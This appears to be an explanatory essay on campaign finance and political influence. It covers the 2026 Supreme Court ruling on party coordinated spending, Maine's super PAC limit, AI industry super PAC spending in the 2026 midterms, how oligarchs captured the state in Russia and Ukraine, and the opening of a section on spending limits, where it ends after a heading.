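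In 2022, two Republican committees and two candidates, including JD Vance, challenged the limits on how much parties can spend in coordination with their candidates. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Vance was vice-president and the government agreed with the challengers, so the Court appointed a lawyer to defend the limits. The Democratic Party's national committees joined the defence. On 30 June 2026, the Court struck down the limits by six votes to three in *NRSC v. FEC*.

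Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a gift to a party is a step removed from a corrupt exchange, because the party decides how to use the money. If a donor earmarks the gift for a particular candidate, the law already counts it as a gift to that candidate. Parties must also disclose what they receive and spend. Kavanaugh concluded that the caps on gifts, the earmarking rules and disclosure were enough together, and that a fourth safeguard restricted speech too much for the protection it added. Most states largely let parties coordinate freely with state candidates, yet no evidence had emerged of donors using this to corrupt anyone.

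Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, set out what a donor could now do. A presidential candidate forms a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties. A donor can then write one cheque that covers the maximum gift to each of them:

$7,000 + $44,300 + (50 × $10,000) = $551,300

The committee divides the money, and most state parties soon send their share to the national party, sometimes on the same day. This was already lawful, but the national party could spend very little of the money on the candidate's bills. Now it can pay for all of the candidate's advertising, polling, rent and catering. The candidate can therefore benefit directly from a gift almost 80 times the $7,000 cap. The donor never has to say whom the money is for, so the earmarking rules do not apply. Voters can learn from disclosure how large the gift was, but not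 whether the candidate promised anything for it.

Kagan's description of the mechanism is convincing. In 2024, Kamala Harris had a joint fundraising committee with 50 state parties and Donald Trump had one with 48, although the controlling opinion in *McCutcheon* had dismissed a committee of that size as "divorced from reality". Each committee had several donors who gave the maximum allowed for its member parties. Kavanaugh replied that bribery is a crime in any case, and that a donor's mere hope that the party will help a certain candidate is not corruption.

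The majority's best evidence is the record of the states, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because people who trade favours for money try to hide it, and some deals could go unnoticed. In *Harper*, Canada's judges accepted a reasonable fear of harm as grounds for a limit, but Kavanaugh held that conjecture could not justify one.

Kavanaugh also argued that the old limits had helped outside groups at the expense of parties. PACs of all kinds raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion. Kagan answered that the Court itself had created much of this imbalance through *Citizens United*, and that *SpeechNow* had added to it.

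### What limits remain

| Recipient | Most one person may give | May it coordinate its spending with a candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and general election | Not applicable |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year for its general account | Yes, without limit since June 2026 |
| State party committee | $10,000 a year | Yes, without limit since June 2026 |
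| Super PAC | No limit | No |

Companies may not give to federal candidates or national parties, but they may give any amount to a super PAC. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Skadden lawyers Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues expect the ruling to make joint fundraising committees grow. They doubt it will hurt super PACs much, because the limits on giving to parties are still tiny compared with what a super PAC can accept.

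The 2026 ruling raised the limit on money that a candidate can direct. Independent spending was already unlimited, but each dollar of it probably helps the candidate less and earns less gratitude, because the candidate cannot plan how to use it. A donor with $500,000 may now prefer to give to a party, while a donor with $50 million still needs a super PAC for most of it.

Some super PACs handle far larger sums. MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump, listed payments of $471 million between 1 January and 23 November in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

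### Maine's limit on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024 nearly 75 per cent of Maine's voters approved a law meant to restore the kind of limit that *SpeechNow* removed, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. The law lets a person or organisation give a PAC no more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local candidates, and requires PACs to disclose what each contributor gave towards such spending.

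Alex Titcomb and two conservative PACs he founded, Dinner Table Action and For Our Future, sued. In their complaint, quoted in The Maine Wire (2025), they pointed out that every federal appeals court to decide the question had rejected such limits.

The law's defenders include Equal Citizens, a campaign group led by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. They argue that *SpeechNow* was wrong because it applied a ruling about spenders to donors. Suppose a senator promises a businessman a tax break in return for $5 million to a super PAC that supports the senator. Even if the super PAC never speaks to the senator, and so spends independently, the senator has sold an official act. In a court filing, Equal Citizens (2025) noted that *Citizens United* described limits on contributions as an accepted way to prevent *quid pro quo* corruption. In a later brief, Equal Citizens (2026) added that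 the framers of the Constitution would have considered a law like Maine's compatible with free speech. That argument may appeal to judges who interpret the Constitution by its original meaning.

A corrupt bargain needs a politician and someone who pays, and the politician may be content for the payment to go to a third party. The argument about donors is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that a limit is constitutional. Bribery law already covers the businessman's deal, and courts would still have to decide whether that law is enough.

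On 15 July 2025, a federal district court in Maine permanently barred the state from enforcing the limit, holding that *Citizens United* rules out such caps, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which had urged the court to do so. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (Miller, 2026) reports on the hearing in Boston on 29 July 2026. The court had not ruled by early December.

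*NRSC v. FEC*, decided a month before the hearing, supports each side in part. Kavanaugh mentioned in passing that super PACs "have a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money", and cited *SpeechNow*. The decision did not depend on that remark, so it does not settle the question, but six justices signed it. Kagan's explanation of how a candidate can sell a favour for a gift to someone else closely matches the argument for Maine's law, but only three justices endorsed it. If the First Circuit upholds the limit, it will be the first appeals court to do so, and the Supreme Court will have a strong reason to take the case. Hawaii and Montana offer another possible route, through the powers that state law gives to corporations.

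### The AI industry's super PACs in 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the AI industry's first chance to use these rules on a large scale, and two networks of super PACs did most of its spending. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman are also among its largest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

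A gift of $25 million is more than 3,500 times what that donor could give a single candidate. Altogether, AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of these groups do not disclose their donors.

The super PACs spent less than half as much on congressional races. Stan puts their spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That was about 2 per cent of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counted in Federal Election Commission filings.

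The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where voters choose each party's candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis based on the commission's records, $21.3 million of that went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI developers, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan's figures total slightly more, with Leading the Future spending over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million to support him.

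Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost in June, even though the group spent little more than half as much as its rival. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group will probably still face a critic in Congress. Bores later said that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Leading the Future became cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. It finished with just over $20 million unspent, although it could legally have spent all of it. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

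AI groups spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. They supported the Republican, Darline Graham, with $4.8 million by Stan's count and nearly $4.1 million by White's. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline". Candidates supported by AI groups also lost Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. In Colorado, Public First's network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who lost.

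The losses look even worse when AI and cryptocurrency companies are counted together. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that these industries had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races decided, and had spent $74.7 million on those losing sides. However, crypto groups had spent over $64 million of that on one failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

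### Why wins and losses do not measure influence

Like other donors, super PACs often support likely winners. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which raises their success rate and can still buy goodwill. According to White's *Election results*, the AI and crypto industries got the outcome they wanted in 80 of 88 seats in the primaries, but that figure does not distinguish races their money changed from races that would have ended the same way without it.

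Losses can also be a misleading measure of how well a super PAC's advertising worked, because super PACs lose when their party has a bad year. Democrats won control of Congress in 2026. SLF PAC, which supports Republican candidates for the Senate, spent $345 million on the general election, and only 3 per cent of it went to winning sides. Its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, spent $282 million and won every race it entered.

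A super PAC may also spend on a race more to influence other politicians than to change the result. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim of the AI groups was to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter regulation. If the threat works, its effect won't show up in election results. But threats become less frightening when they fail, and White thinks members of Congress have much less reason to fear the crypto groups after Brown's victory in Ohio.

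Wins and losses alone therefore cannot show how much influence the AI industry gained. A better test would compare what legislators do about AI over the next two years with what they would have done without the spending. What they would have done is difficult to establish, and by December 2026 the new Congress had not yet met.

### Many elections and many points of entry

Donors in the United States have an unusual number of places to spend money on politics. All 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate are up for election every two years. States also elect governors and legislatures, and many hold votes on individual laws. Voters choose party candidates in primaries, and most candidates have to raise much of their own money, so a donor who dislikes a party's position can look for a sympathetic candidate without first persuading the party. In Britain, party organisations control who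 may stand under their name, and MPs usually vote as their party leadership asks.

Intervening in a single race can be cheap for a billionaire. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober in a Republican House primary in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Gober won the nomination. The advertisement called him a "Trump conservative" and did not explicitly mention AI. Primaries are especially attractive to donors in seats that one party nearly always wins, because the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress.

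Donors can also hedge across parties and levels of government. Leading the Future and Public First each run one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which has its own dispute over AI regulation. A company that fails to get a national law from Congress can still try to stop or shape laws state by state.

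The 2026 ruling might make parties more important as intermediaries, because they can now spend freely in coordination with their candidates. Some scholars who generally support campaign finance limits favoured this change. But a super PAC can still enter any race without a party's permission, so the effect may be small.

Gaining some influence in this system is much easier than controlling it. One House seat provides one vote out of 435, and the House is only one of the places where a federal bill can be blocked. White similarly said before the New York primary that even if Bores won, one fairly junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation.

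## How did wealth gain control of the state in Russia and Ukraine?

In Russia in the 1990s, and for longer in Ukraine, a few business owners gained far more control over the state than a rich donor can in the United States. They acquired national television channels, government posts and a large part of the state's industry. Both countries had laws on campaign spending and on the sale of public property, but their courts and regulators were too weak to enforce them against powerful people. In a 1999 survey of firms, both ranked among the post-communist countries with the most state capture.

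### Privatisation under weak courts

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, Russia inherited thousands of state enterprises and almost no company law. From 1992 to 1994 the government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares, and let managers and workers take large stakes in their own firms. Soviet-era managers, known as red directors, gained the most because they already controlled their firms' premises and accounts, and sometimes also ran the auction for shares.

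Gazprom, the gas monopoly, is the largest example. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, calculates that the shares it exchanged for vouchers were worth $2.5 billion at October 1995 prices, and that at least $1 billion of this went to its managers and workers. Gazprom ran the regional auctions. It also received 10 per cent of its own shares and later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its top executives.

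Many managers had grown rich before they owned the enterprises they ran. Someone with an export licence could buy oil or metal at the controlled domestic price, sell it abroad for far more, and keep the profit in a private trading company. Others obtained cheap state credit, and inflation wiped out most of the real value of their debt.

Anyone cheated in these deals had little recourse. Judges earned little, depended on local officials for their offices and housing, and had hardly any experience with shareholder disputes. Some companies kept their own share registers and could delete an unwelcome investor's name. Owners who couldn't rely on the courts to protect their property needed armed guards or a friend in government, and most large owners had both.

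### Loans for shares

By the autumn of 1995 the Russian government was badly short of money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year but had raised only about $36 million by September. Parliament had forbidden it to sell stakes in oil companies. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, proposed that the state get round the ban by pledging shares as security for loans.

The Russian government borrowed about $800 million against stakes in 12 large companies, including the oil producers Yukos, Sibneft and LUKoil and the metals company Norilsk Nickel. If it did not repay the loans by September 1996, each lender could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders usually sold the shares to themselves.

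The auctions for the right to lend were rigged as well, and a commentary in The Moscow Times at the time called the winners "this government's gang of buddies". Surgutneftegaz, another oil company, held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won. In other auctions, the organisers disqualified rivals over paperwork. More than once, a disqualified bidder opened the envelope and revealed an offer tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning one.

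The lenders had a strong interest in keeping President Boris Yeltsin in office because they paid before the June 1996 election but could take the shares only after it. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, looked likely to win and cancel the deals. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, disliked how the auctions were run but still thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without them.

### Have people overstated the auctions' importance?

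Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but argues that they mattered far less than most accounts suggest. The pledged shares were worth $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of a tiny stock market. That is less than Gazprom alone gave away for vouchers. Treisman also compares the prices the winners paid with the shares' market prices when the programme began.

| Company and stake | Winner | State received ($ million) | Market value, October 1995 ($ million) | Discount |
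|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos, 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 160 | 291 | 45% |
| Sibneft, 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107 | 128 | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel, 38% | Potanin | 230 | 264 | 13% |
| LUKoil, 5% | Its managers | 41 | 383 | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz, 40% | Its managers | 88 | 288 | 69% |

The three oligarchs got discounts totaling about $185 million, while the managers of the other two companies got $542 million. Governments elsewhere have sold shares in state companies at an average discount of about 34 per cent, so the oligarchs' prices were not unusual. Foreign investors had also turned the shares down. By one account, the financier George Soros told an associate of Berezovsky that "This package is worth nothing" because the Communists would cancel the sale.

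The new owners first squeezed out minority shareholders, by both fair and unfair means, and then ran their companies well. Between 1999 and 2003, oil and gas output rose by 62 per cent at the companies won by oligarchs, 46 per cent at those won by their own managers and 15 per cent at three companies that stayed in state hands. Only eight of the 87 Russians on the 2008 Forbes list of billionaires had any connection to loans for shares.

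These figures are good evidence that the auctions did not create Russia's unequal economy, but weaker evidence about political power. The market price in October 1995 already reflected the danger of a Communist victory. Ordinary investors could do nothing about that danger, but the lenders could use their banks, newspapers and television to reduce it, so the shares were worth more to them than to anyone else. After Yeltsin won, the three oligarchs' stakes were worth about $350 million more on the market than the state had received for them, nearly double the earlier gap. Other influences on share prices may explain part of the rise.

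Treisman's best political argument is that the oligarchs would have supported Yeltsin anyway, since a Communist president threatened everything they owned. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television channel, NTV, to support Yeltsin. If the other oligarchs would have supported him regardless, the government sold the shares cheaply in return for support it could have had for nothing. It is also unclear why the government did not repay the loans after the election and resell the shares for more. Treisman guesses that officials were too preoccupied with Yeltsin's failing heart, and notes that no concrete allegation of a payoff has emerged.

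### The 1996 presidential campaign

Yeltsin began 1996 with very low approval ratings. Russian law capped a person's donations to a candidate at $577 and a candidate's spending at $2,887,500, according to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections. Estimates of what Yeltsin's campaign spent range from $700 million to $2 billion, or roughly 240 to 700 times the limit, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian presidential election, 1996*. These estimates are very uncertain, but even if the lowest were ten times too high, the campaign would still have spent far more than the law allowed.

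Some of this spending may have been lawful. OSCE/ODIHR (1996), the election observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reported that a separate organisation could spend without limit on a candidate's behalf. This offered a way round the law, much like super PACs in the United States, although super PACs, unlike these organisations, have to publish their accounts.

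The limit was also unrealistically low, at about two cents per inhabitant of the world's largest country. The ACE Project argues that such limits lead every party to falsify its accounts and look for illegal money. The Russian elections website democracy.ru made the same complaint about a later presidential limit of about $1.6 million. When no serious candidate can comply, a regulator has to punish everyone or choose whom to punish, and the choice is likely to favour the government.

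The money paid for a "Vote or Lose" tour by the country's biggest rock and pop stars and for *God Forbid!*, a free newspaper with a print run in the millions. According to NeMoskva (2026), the newspaper printed warnings that a Communist victory would bring repression and shortages, but no direct appeals to vote for Yeltsin.

Television probably mattered more. IFES, an organisation that advises on elections, cites monitoring by the European Institute for the Media, which found that Yeltsin received 53 per cent of broadcast time before the first round of the 1996 presidential election and Zyuganov 18 per cent. Before the second round, the monitors scored each mention of a candidate for its tone, and Yeltsin's total was plus 247 while Zyuganov's was minus 240. NTV had criticised the government so sharply in 1995 that it faced two investigations, but by June 1996 it was covering Yeltsin favourably.

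Yeltsin's side also used state money. The International Monetary Fund lent Russia about $10 billion, which helped the government pay overdue wages and pensions, and Yeltsin doubled the minimum pension in May. The Moscow Times linked a transfer of 5 trillion roubles (about $1 billion) from the central bank to a general loosening of monetary discipline for the election. In Tatarstan, observers found evidence that local officials had threatened to cut off villages' gas if people did not vote for Yeltsin.

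Yeltsin beat Zyuganov by 35 per cent to 32 in the first round and by 54 to 40 in the second. No one has separated the effect of the oligarchs' money and television from that of government spending, pressure from officials and fear of communism. OSCE/ODIHR concluded that the result accurately reflected voters' wishes on the day, although unequal coverage and resources had marred the process. OSCE/ODIHR also offered one piece of circumstantial evidence that television could move votes. Support for Alexander Lebed, a retired general who came third, rose late in the campaign, after Yeltsin's managers decided to give him more airtime.

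### Owners in television and in government

Gusinsky owned NTV, and Berezovsky effectively controlled ORT, the channel with the widest reach, though the state held 51 per cent of its shares. Both men benefited from Yeltsin's victory. NTV got all the airtime on a frequency it had previously shared, and Berezovsky became deputy secretary of the Security Council, which coordinates defence and security policy. Potanin, the banker behind loans for shares, became a first deputy prime minister in August 1996, just before the deadline for repaying the loans.

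Berezovsky claimed that year that seven bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman calls this nonsense and estimates the revenues of their main industrial companies at about 6 per cent of GDP, or 15 per cent on the most generous assumptions. But share of GDP is a poor guide to political power, since a small share that includes the main television news may give its owners more political influence than a large share made up of nickel mines.

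The Globalist, an online magazine, goes further than Berezovsky and argues that the oligarchs "owned the state". The 1997 sale of Svyazinvest, a telecoms company, is evidence against this. Ministers held an honest auction, and Potanin won with a very high bid. Gusinsky had expected Potanin to lose, and he and Berezovsky used their newspapers and channels to attack the reformers in government. Their journalists soon reported that five members of the privatisation team had received advances of $90,000 each for a book, and several officials lost their posts in the scandal. The oligarchs could therefore bring down a minister, but they had no shared demands and could not always stop the government from selling to someone else.

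### Favours for firms in Russia's regions

The best statistical evidence of state capture comes from Russia's regions, which made many of their own rules on tax and business. In *Laws for Sale* (2005), Slinko, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya searched regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000 for tax breaks, subsidised loans, gifts of state property and other special treatment given to any of 978 large firms. They measured capture by how concentrated a region's favours were among a few firms. If one firm gets all five of a region's tax breaks, it probably dominates the legislature, whereas no firm does if the five breaks go to five different firms.

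Politically powerful firms performed better on average. In regions with more capture, firms without connections did worse, small businesses grew more slowly and the government was less able to collect tax. The study found no evidence that capture slowed a region's overall growth, so the favours may mostly have moved wealth from weaker firms to stronger ones. Successful firms also find it easier to win favours, which may partly explain why powerful firms performed better.

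A business owner who wanted favourable rules could pay the governor for them or become governor. *Businessman Candidates*, by Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya, models this choice and tests the model on elections for governor. In the model, owners have little to gain by running where the press is free and government is open, because a governor who breaks campaign promises to help a firm is punished heavily. Where the press and other checks are weak, owners can influence policy whether or not they hold office, and holding office saves them the cost of lobbying. But if the office is lucrative enough, professional politicians compete hard for it and keep the owners out.

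Business owners ran for governor in regions with little media freedom or transparency, but among those regions they were less common where office brought the largest gains. Several won, including Roman Abramovich, Berezovsky's partner in Sibneft, who became governor of Chukotka in the far north-east in December 2000 with about 90 per cent of the vote.

Most firms did not put their own people in office and instead paid for campaigns secretly. *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing* (Mironov and Zhuravskaya, 2012) tracked money that large firms siphoned out of their accounts and found that firms with public contracts used it to fund regional campaigns. The paper used differences in the quality of tax inspectors to test whether the payments won contracts. A firm with a poor inspector can hide money more easily, and the quality of its inspector has little to do with how well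 the firm does its work. Firms that could hide more money for this reason later won more contracts. A limit on reported donations would not have affected these payments.

### What NTV did to the 1999 vote

By the parliamentary election of December 1999, the two television owners were on opposite sides. ORT promoted Unity, a party formed a few months earlier to support the prime minister, Vladimir Putin, and attacked Unity's rivals. NTV supported the opposition. It was the only national channel that the government did not control, and about three quarters of the population could receive it.

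*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared places that could receive NTV with similar places that could not. Which places got the signal was largely accidental, because NTV had taken over transmitters the Soviet Union built for an educational channel. Where people could receive NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

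These effects are large relative to Unity's national vote of about 23 per cent. If NTV had the same effect everywhere it could be seen, it reduced the party's national vote by 6 or 7 percentage points. The study also followed individual voters and found that NTV's viewers became more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for their voting intentions a month earlier.

The result measures the effect of one dissenting channel when every other national channel backed the government. In a country with many independent channels, adding another would probably have a much smaller effect. NTV was independent of the government, but its owner, Gusinsky, had interests of his own. But the study helps explain why Putin's government moved against NTV so soon.

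### How the owners lost

When Putin became president in 2000, he needed no new laws to deal with the oligarchs. Almost every large fortune of the 1990s involved some breach of existing rules, so prosecutors could choose whom to charge.

The authorities began with Gusinsky, whom police arrested in June 2000. In July he agreed to sell his media company to state-controlled Gazprom, and a minister countersigned a document promising that the charges would be dropped. Gazprom took over NTV's newsroom the following April. Gazprom had a legitimate claim, because Gusinsky owed it a great deal of money, but in *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had used his detention to bargain with him.

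Berezovsky had helped bring Putin to power. After ORT criticised Putin over the sinking of the submarine *Kursk* in August 2000, Berezovsky gave up his shares in the channel and went into exile.

Khodorkovsky, who had financed opposition parties and had allies in parliament, lost the most. Armed officers arrested him in October 2003. Yukos was still worth $32.8 billion on the stock market at the end of that year. The authorities then demanded more tax than the company could pay, and auctioned its main oil field business to a little-known firm. Rosneft, a state oil company, bought that firm within days. Yukos no longer existed by the end of 2007, and Khodorkovsky stayed in prison until 2013.

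The owners who lost everything were those who had opposed the president or might have been able to. The government could say that it was recovering property the oligarchs had acquired unfairly, but Potanin kept Norilsk Nickel and Abramovich sold most of Sibneft to Gazprom in 2005 for about $13 billion, even though both companies had been part of loans for shares. The Globalist compares the billionaires who remained to "temporary custodians of their wealth".

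Weak law had made political power in Russia cheap to buy but hard to keep. A buyer who wants a 10 per cent return would pay about $1 billion for a company that earns its owner $100 million a year. If there is also a one in ten chance each year that the state will seize the company, the buyer would pay only about half as much, and would have about a one in three chance of still owning it after ten years.

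A favour from a minister costs little when no court or parliament can block it, but then nothing stops the next minister from taking it back. The oligarchs had paid for access to particular people, and that access was worth little once those people were gone. Owners who understood this moved money to London or Switzerland, where stronger courts would protect it.

### Ukraine's rival groups

Ukraine's privatisation was as murky as Russia's, but it produced several business groups that no president managed to subdue for long. The larger ones typically owned heavy industry and a television channel, and had a group of friendly members of parliament.

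| Owner | Main businesses | Television | Political role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinat Akhmetov | Steel, coal, electricity | Ukraina | Backed the Party of Regions and sat in parliament for it |
| Viktor Pinchuk | Steel pipes | ICTV, STB, Novyi Kanal | Member of parliament; son-in-law of President Leonid Kuchma |
| Ihor Kolomoisky | Banking, oil, metals | 1+1 | Regional governor in 2014–15; allies in several parliamentary factions |
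| Dmytro Firtash | Gas trading, chemicals | Inter | Backed the Party of Regions |
| Petro Poroshenko | Confectionery | Channel 5 | Minister, then president from 2014 to 2019 |

A television channel was useful to its owner even if it lost money. The owner could use it to praise a friendly minister, attack a rival's business or support a new party, or could just threaten to do so. A parliamentary faction of 20 or 30 members could decide whether a government had a majority, and its backer could ask for a ministry or the management of a state company in return for its votes.

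Rivalry among these groups kept elections competitive. No group could be sure of controlling the next president, and each had reason to fear one controlled by a rival, so it was prudent to finance more than one party and keep a television channel that could support the opposition. Presidential candidates could always find money and airtime, and sitting presidents lost in 1994, 2010 and 2019. The political scientist Lucan Way calls this "pluralism by default" because it depended on no one being strong enough to end it.

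A change of government could reverse a privatisation, as it did with the steelworks Kryvorizhstal. In June 2004 Kuchma's government sold it to Akhmetov and Pinchuk for about $800 million, under conditions that excluded higher foreign offers. That autumn, officials falsified the presidential election in favour of Kuchma's chosen successor, Viktor Yanukovych. Most big television channels supported Yanukovych, but Poroshenko's small Channel 5 broadcast the protests that became known as the Orange Revolution, and the opposition candidate won a repeat of the vote. Courts then annulled the sale of Kryvorizhstal, and in October 2005 the state sold it again in a televised auction for $4.8 billion. Akhmetov and Pinchuk were not jailed, and they kept nearly all of their other companies.

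In Russia, a state company had acquired Yukos in an auction with one real bidder. In Ukraine, the open resale raised six times the original price for the public. But Ukraine's next government did not reopen most of the other doubtful privatisations, and the groups kept getting favours from whichever minister they could reach, despite their rivalry. Voters could remove a president, though often only by choosing a candidate whom another oligarch supported.

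In *Are Oligarchs Productive?* (2008), Gorodnichenko and Grygorenko examined whether this kind of ownership harmed the companies. They argued that oligarchs with political protection have more reason than other owners to invest, because the state is less likely to take the proceeds, and that they can gain more from joining suppliers and customers into one group. Using data on almost 2,000 Ukrainian joint-stock companies, they found that oligarchs could improve their firms' performance relative to other firms. Like Treisman's figures on Russian oil, this finding concerns efficiency inside the firm and does not measure what rivals lost through unequal treatment or what the public lost when the state sold assets cheaply.

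Supporting a winning candidate did not guarantee favorable treatment in Ukraine either. In 2016 the state took over Kolomoisky's bank, PrivatBank, after finding a shortfall of about $5.5 billion in its accounts. Kolomoisky's television channel, 1+1, had made the actor Volodymyr Zelensky famous, and it helped Zelensky's 2019 presidential campaign. A year after Zelensky won, parliament, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, passed a law that prevented former owners of failed banks from getting them back. In 2025 England's High Court ruled that Kolomoisky and a partner had defrauded PrivatBank.

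### Ukraine's party finance law

The protests that drove Yanukovych from office in 2014 made it easier to reform political finance. A law of October 2015 gave annual state grants to parties that had won at least 5 per cent of the vote, mostly in proportion to their votes. It also limited what a person could give a party in a year to 400 times the monthly minimum wage, a little over $20,000 at first, and let a company give twice that. Parties had to file accounts every quarter, and a new anti-corruption agency published them.

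The grants gave parties income that did not come from oligarchs, and journalists could check the published accounts. Parliament suspended the reporting duty during the pandemic but restored it in 2023, and the formal rules are now strict.

The law regulated the parties' official accounts much more effectively than the oligarchs' other channels of influence. A media owner could give a party favourable news coverage, or sell it advertising below the market price, without appearing in the accounts as a large donor. Secret payments to individual members of parliament did not appear in the accounts at all. The new limits constrained donors who owned television stations less than donors who had only money.

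### The 2021 law on oligarchs

In September 2021 Ukraine tried a more direct method, a law that defined an oligarch as someone who meets at least three of four tests: taking part in political life, having significant influence over the media, owning a monopoly, and having assets above about $85 million. The National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, would decide who qualified and put their names on a public register. Those listed could not finance parties or campaigns or buy state property in large privatisations, and officials would have to declare their contacts with them.

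The idea has some merit, because it treats wealth, media ownership and political activity as parts of one problem, while a contribution limit deals with only one of them. The law's weakness is that the president's own council decides who goes on the list. Presidents in Ukraine run against oligarchs or candidates they support, so a president can use the list against electoral rivals. Poroshenko, Zelensky's predecessor and main rival, was an obvious target.

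The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, made this objection in June 2023. It called the law a "personal" approach because it singles out individuals, and thought its vague tests and weak procedural safeguards left too much room for arbitrary or political use. It recommended that Ukraine not apply the law in that form and instead take a "systemic" approach, with stronger competition law, transparent media ownership, cleaner public procurement, better control of party finance and independent courts. These measures take longer, but they also apply to people who become rich later. The government delayed applying the law, and by the end of 2024 it had put no one on the register.

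The law still had some effect. Poroshenko transferred two channels to their staff in November 2021. In July 2022 Akhmetov gave up the broadcasting licences of the country's largest media group, citing the law.

### Wealth and media since the invasion

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 damaged Ukraine's oligarchs more than any law had. Russian forces destroyed or captured Akhmetov's two steelworks in Mariupol, and Forbes Ukraine estimated that he lost more than $9 billion that year. In November 2022 the Ukrainian government used its wartime powers to take over five strategic companies, including two oil firms in which Kolomoisky had large stakes. In September 2023 police arrested Kolomoisky on fraud charges, which he denies.

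From the first days of the invasion, Ukraine's main television channels shared a single government-backed news broadcast, the "telemarathon". Poroshenko's former channels were left out. In surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who trusted the broadcast fell from 69 per cent in May 2022 to 36 per cent in February 2024.

Much of the power the oligarchs lost has gone to the president. Martial law rules out elections, and in February 2025 Zelensky imposed sanctions that froze the assets of his rival Poroshenko without a trial. Some of these powers are ordinary in a war of survival, but they also resemble the means Putin's government used to take control of Russian television and industry.

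### What differed between the two countries

Russia's 1993 constitution created a very strong presidency, and in 1996 nearly all the leading business owners backed the same candidate, the incumbent Boris Yeltsin. They wavered only briefly that April, when officials spoke of repaying the loans for shares and some of the owners began meeting Zyuganov. Yeltsin's victory preserved an office that could dismiss governments, direct prosecutors and draw on oil and gas revenue. When his successor no longer needed the owners, they had no other institution to turn to.

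Ukrainian owners mostly backed different candidates. The settlement that ended the Orange Revolution moved powers from the president to parliament, so a group that lost the presidency could still bargain through its faction there. Yanukovych regained those powers in 2010 and used them to enrich people close to him, but the other groups still had television channels and members of parliament. During the 2014 protests against him, many members of his own party deserted him.

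Ukraine also had checks that no oligarch controlled. Voters protested in the streets in 2004 and 2014, and foreign lenders made their loans conditional on reform. In July 2025 parliament put the country's two main anti-corruption bodies under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Protests broke out despite the war, the European Union objected, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later.

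## Do limits on donations and spending change who wins elections?

Limits on political money can change who wins elections, but the effects are usually modest. In Britain, Canada and Brazil, more candidates ran when spending limits were lower. Incumbents also did worse under lower limits in Brazil, and probably in Britain. In France, state refunds of campaign costs seem to have helped challengers more than spending limits did. Researchers know less about limits on donations, and most of the best evidence comes from small, cheap contests.

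### Whom should a spending limit help?

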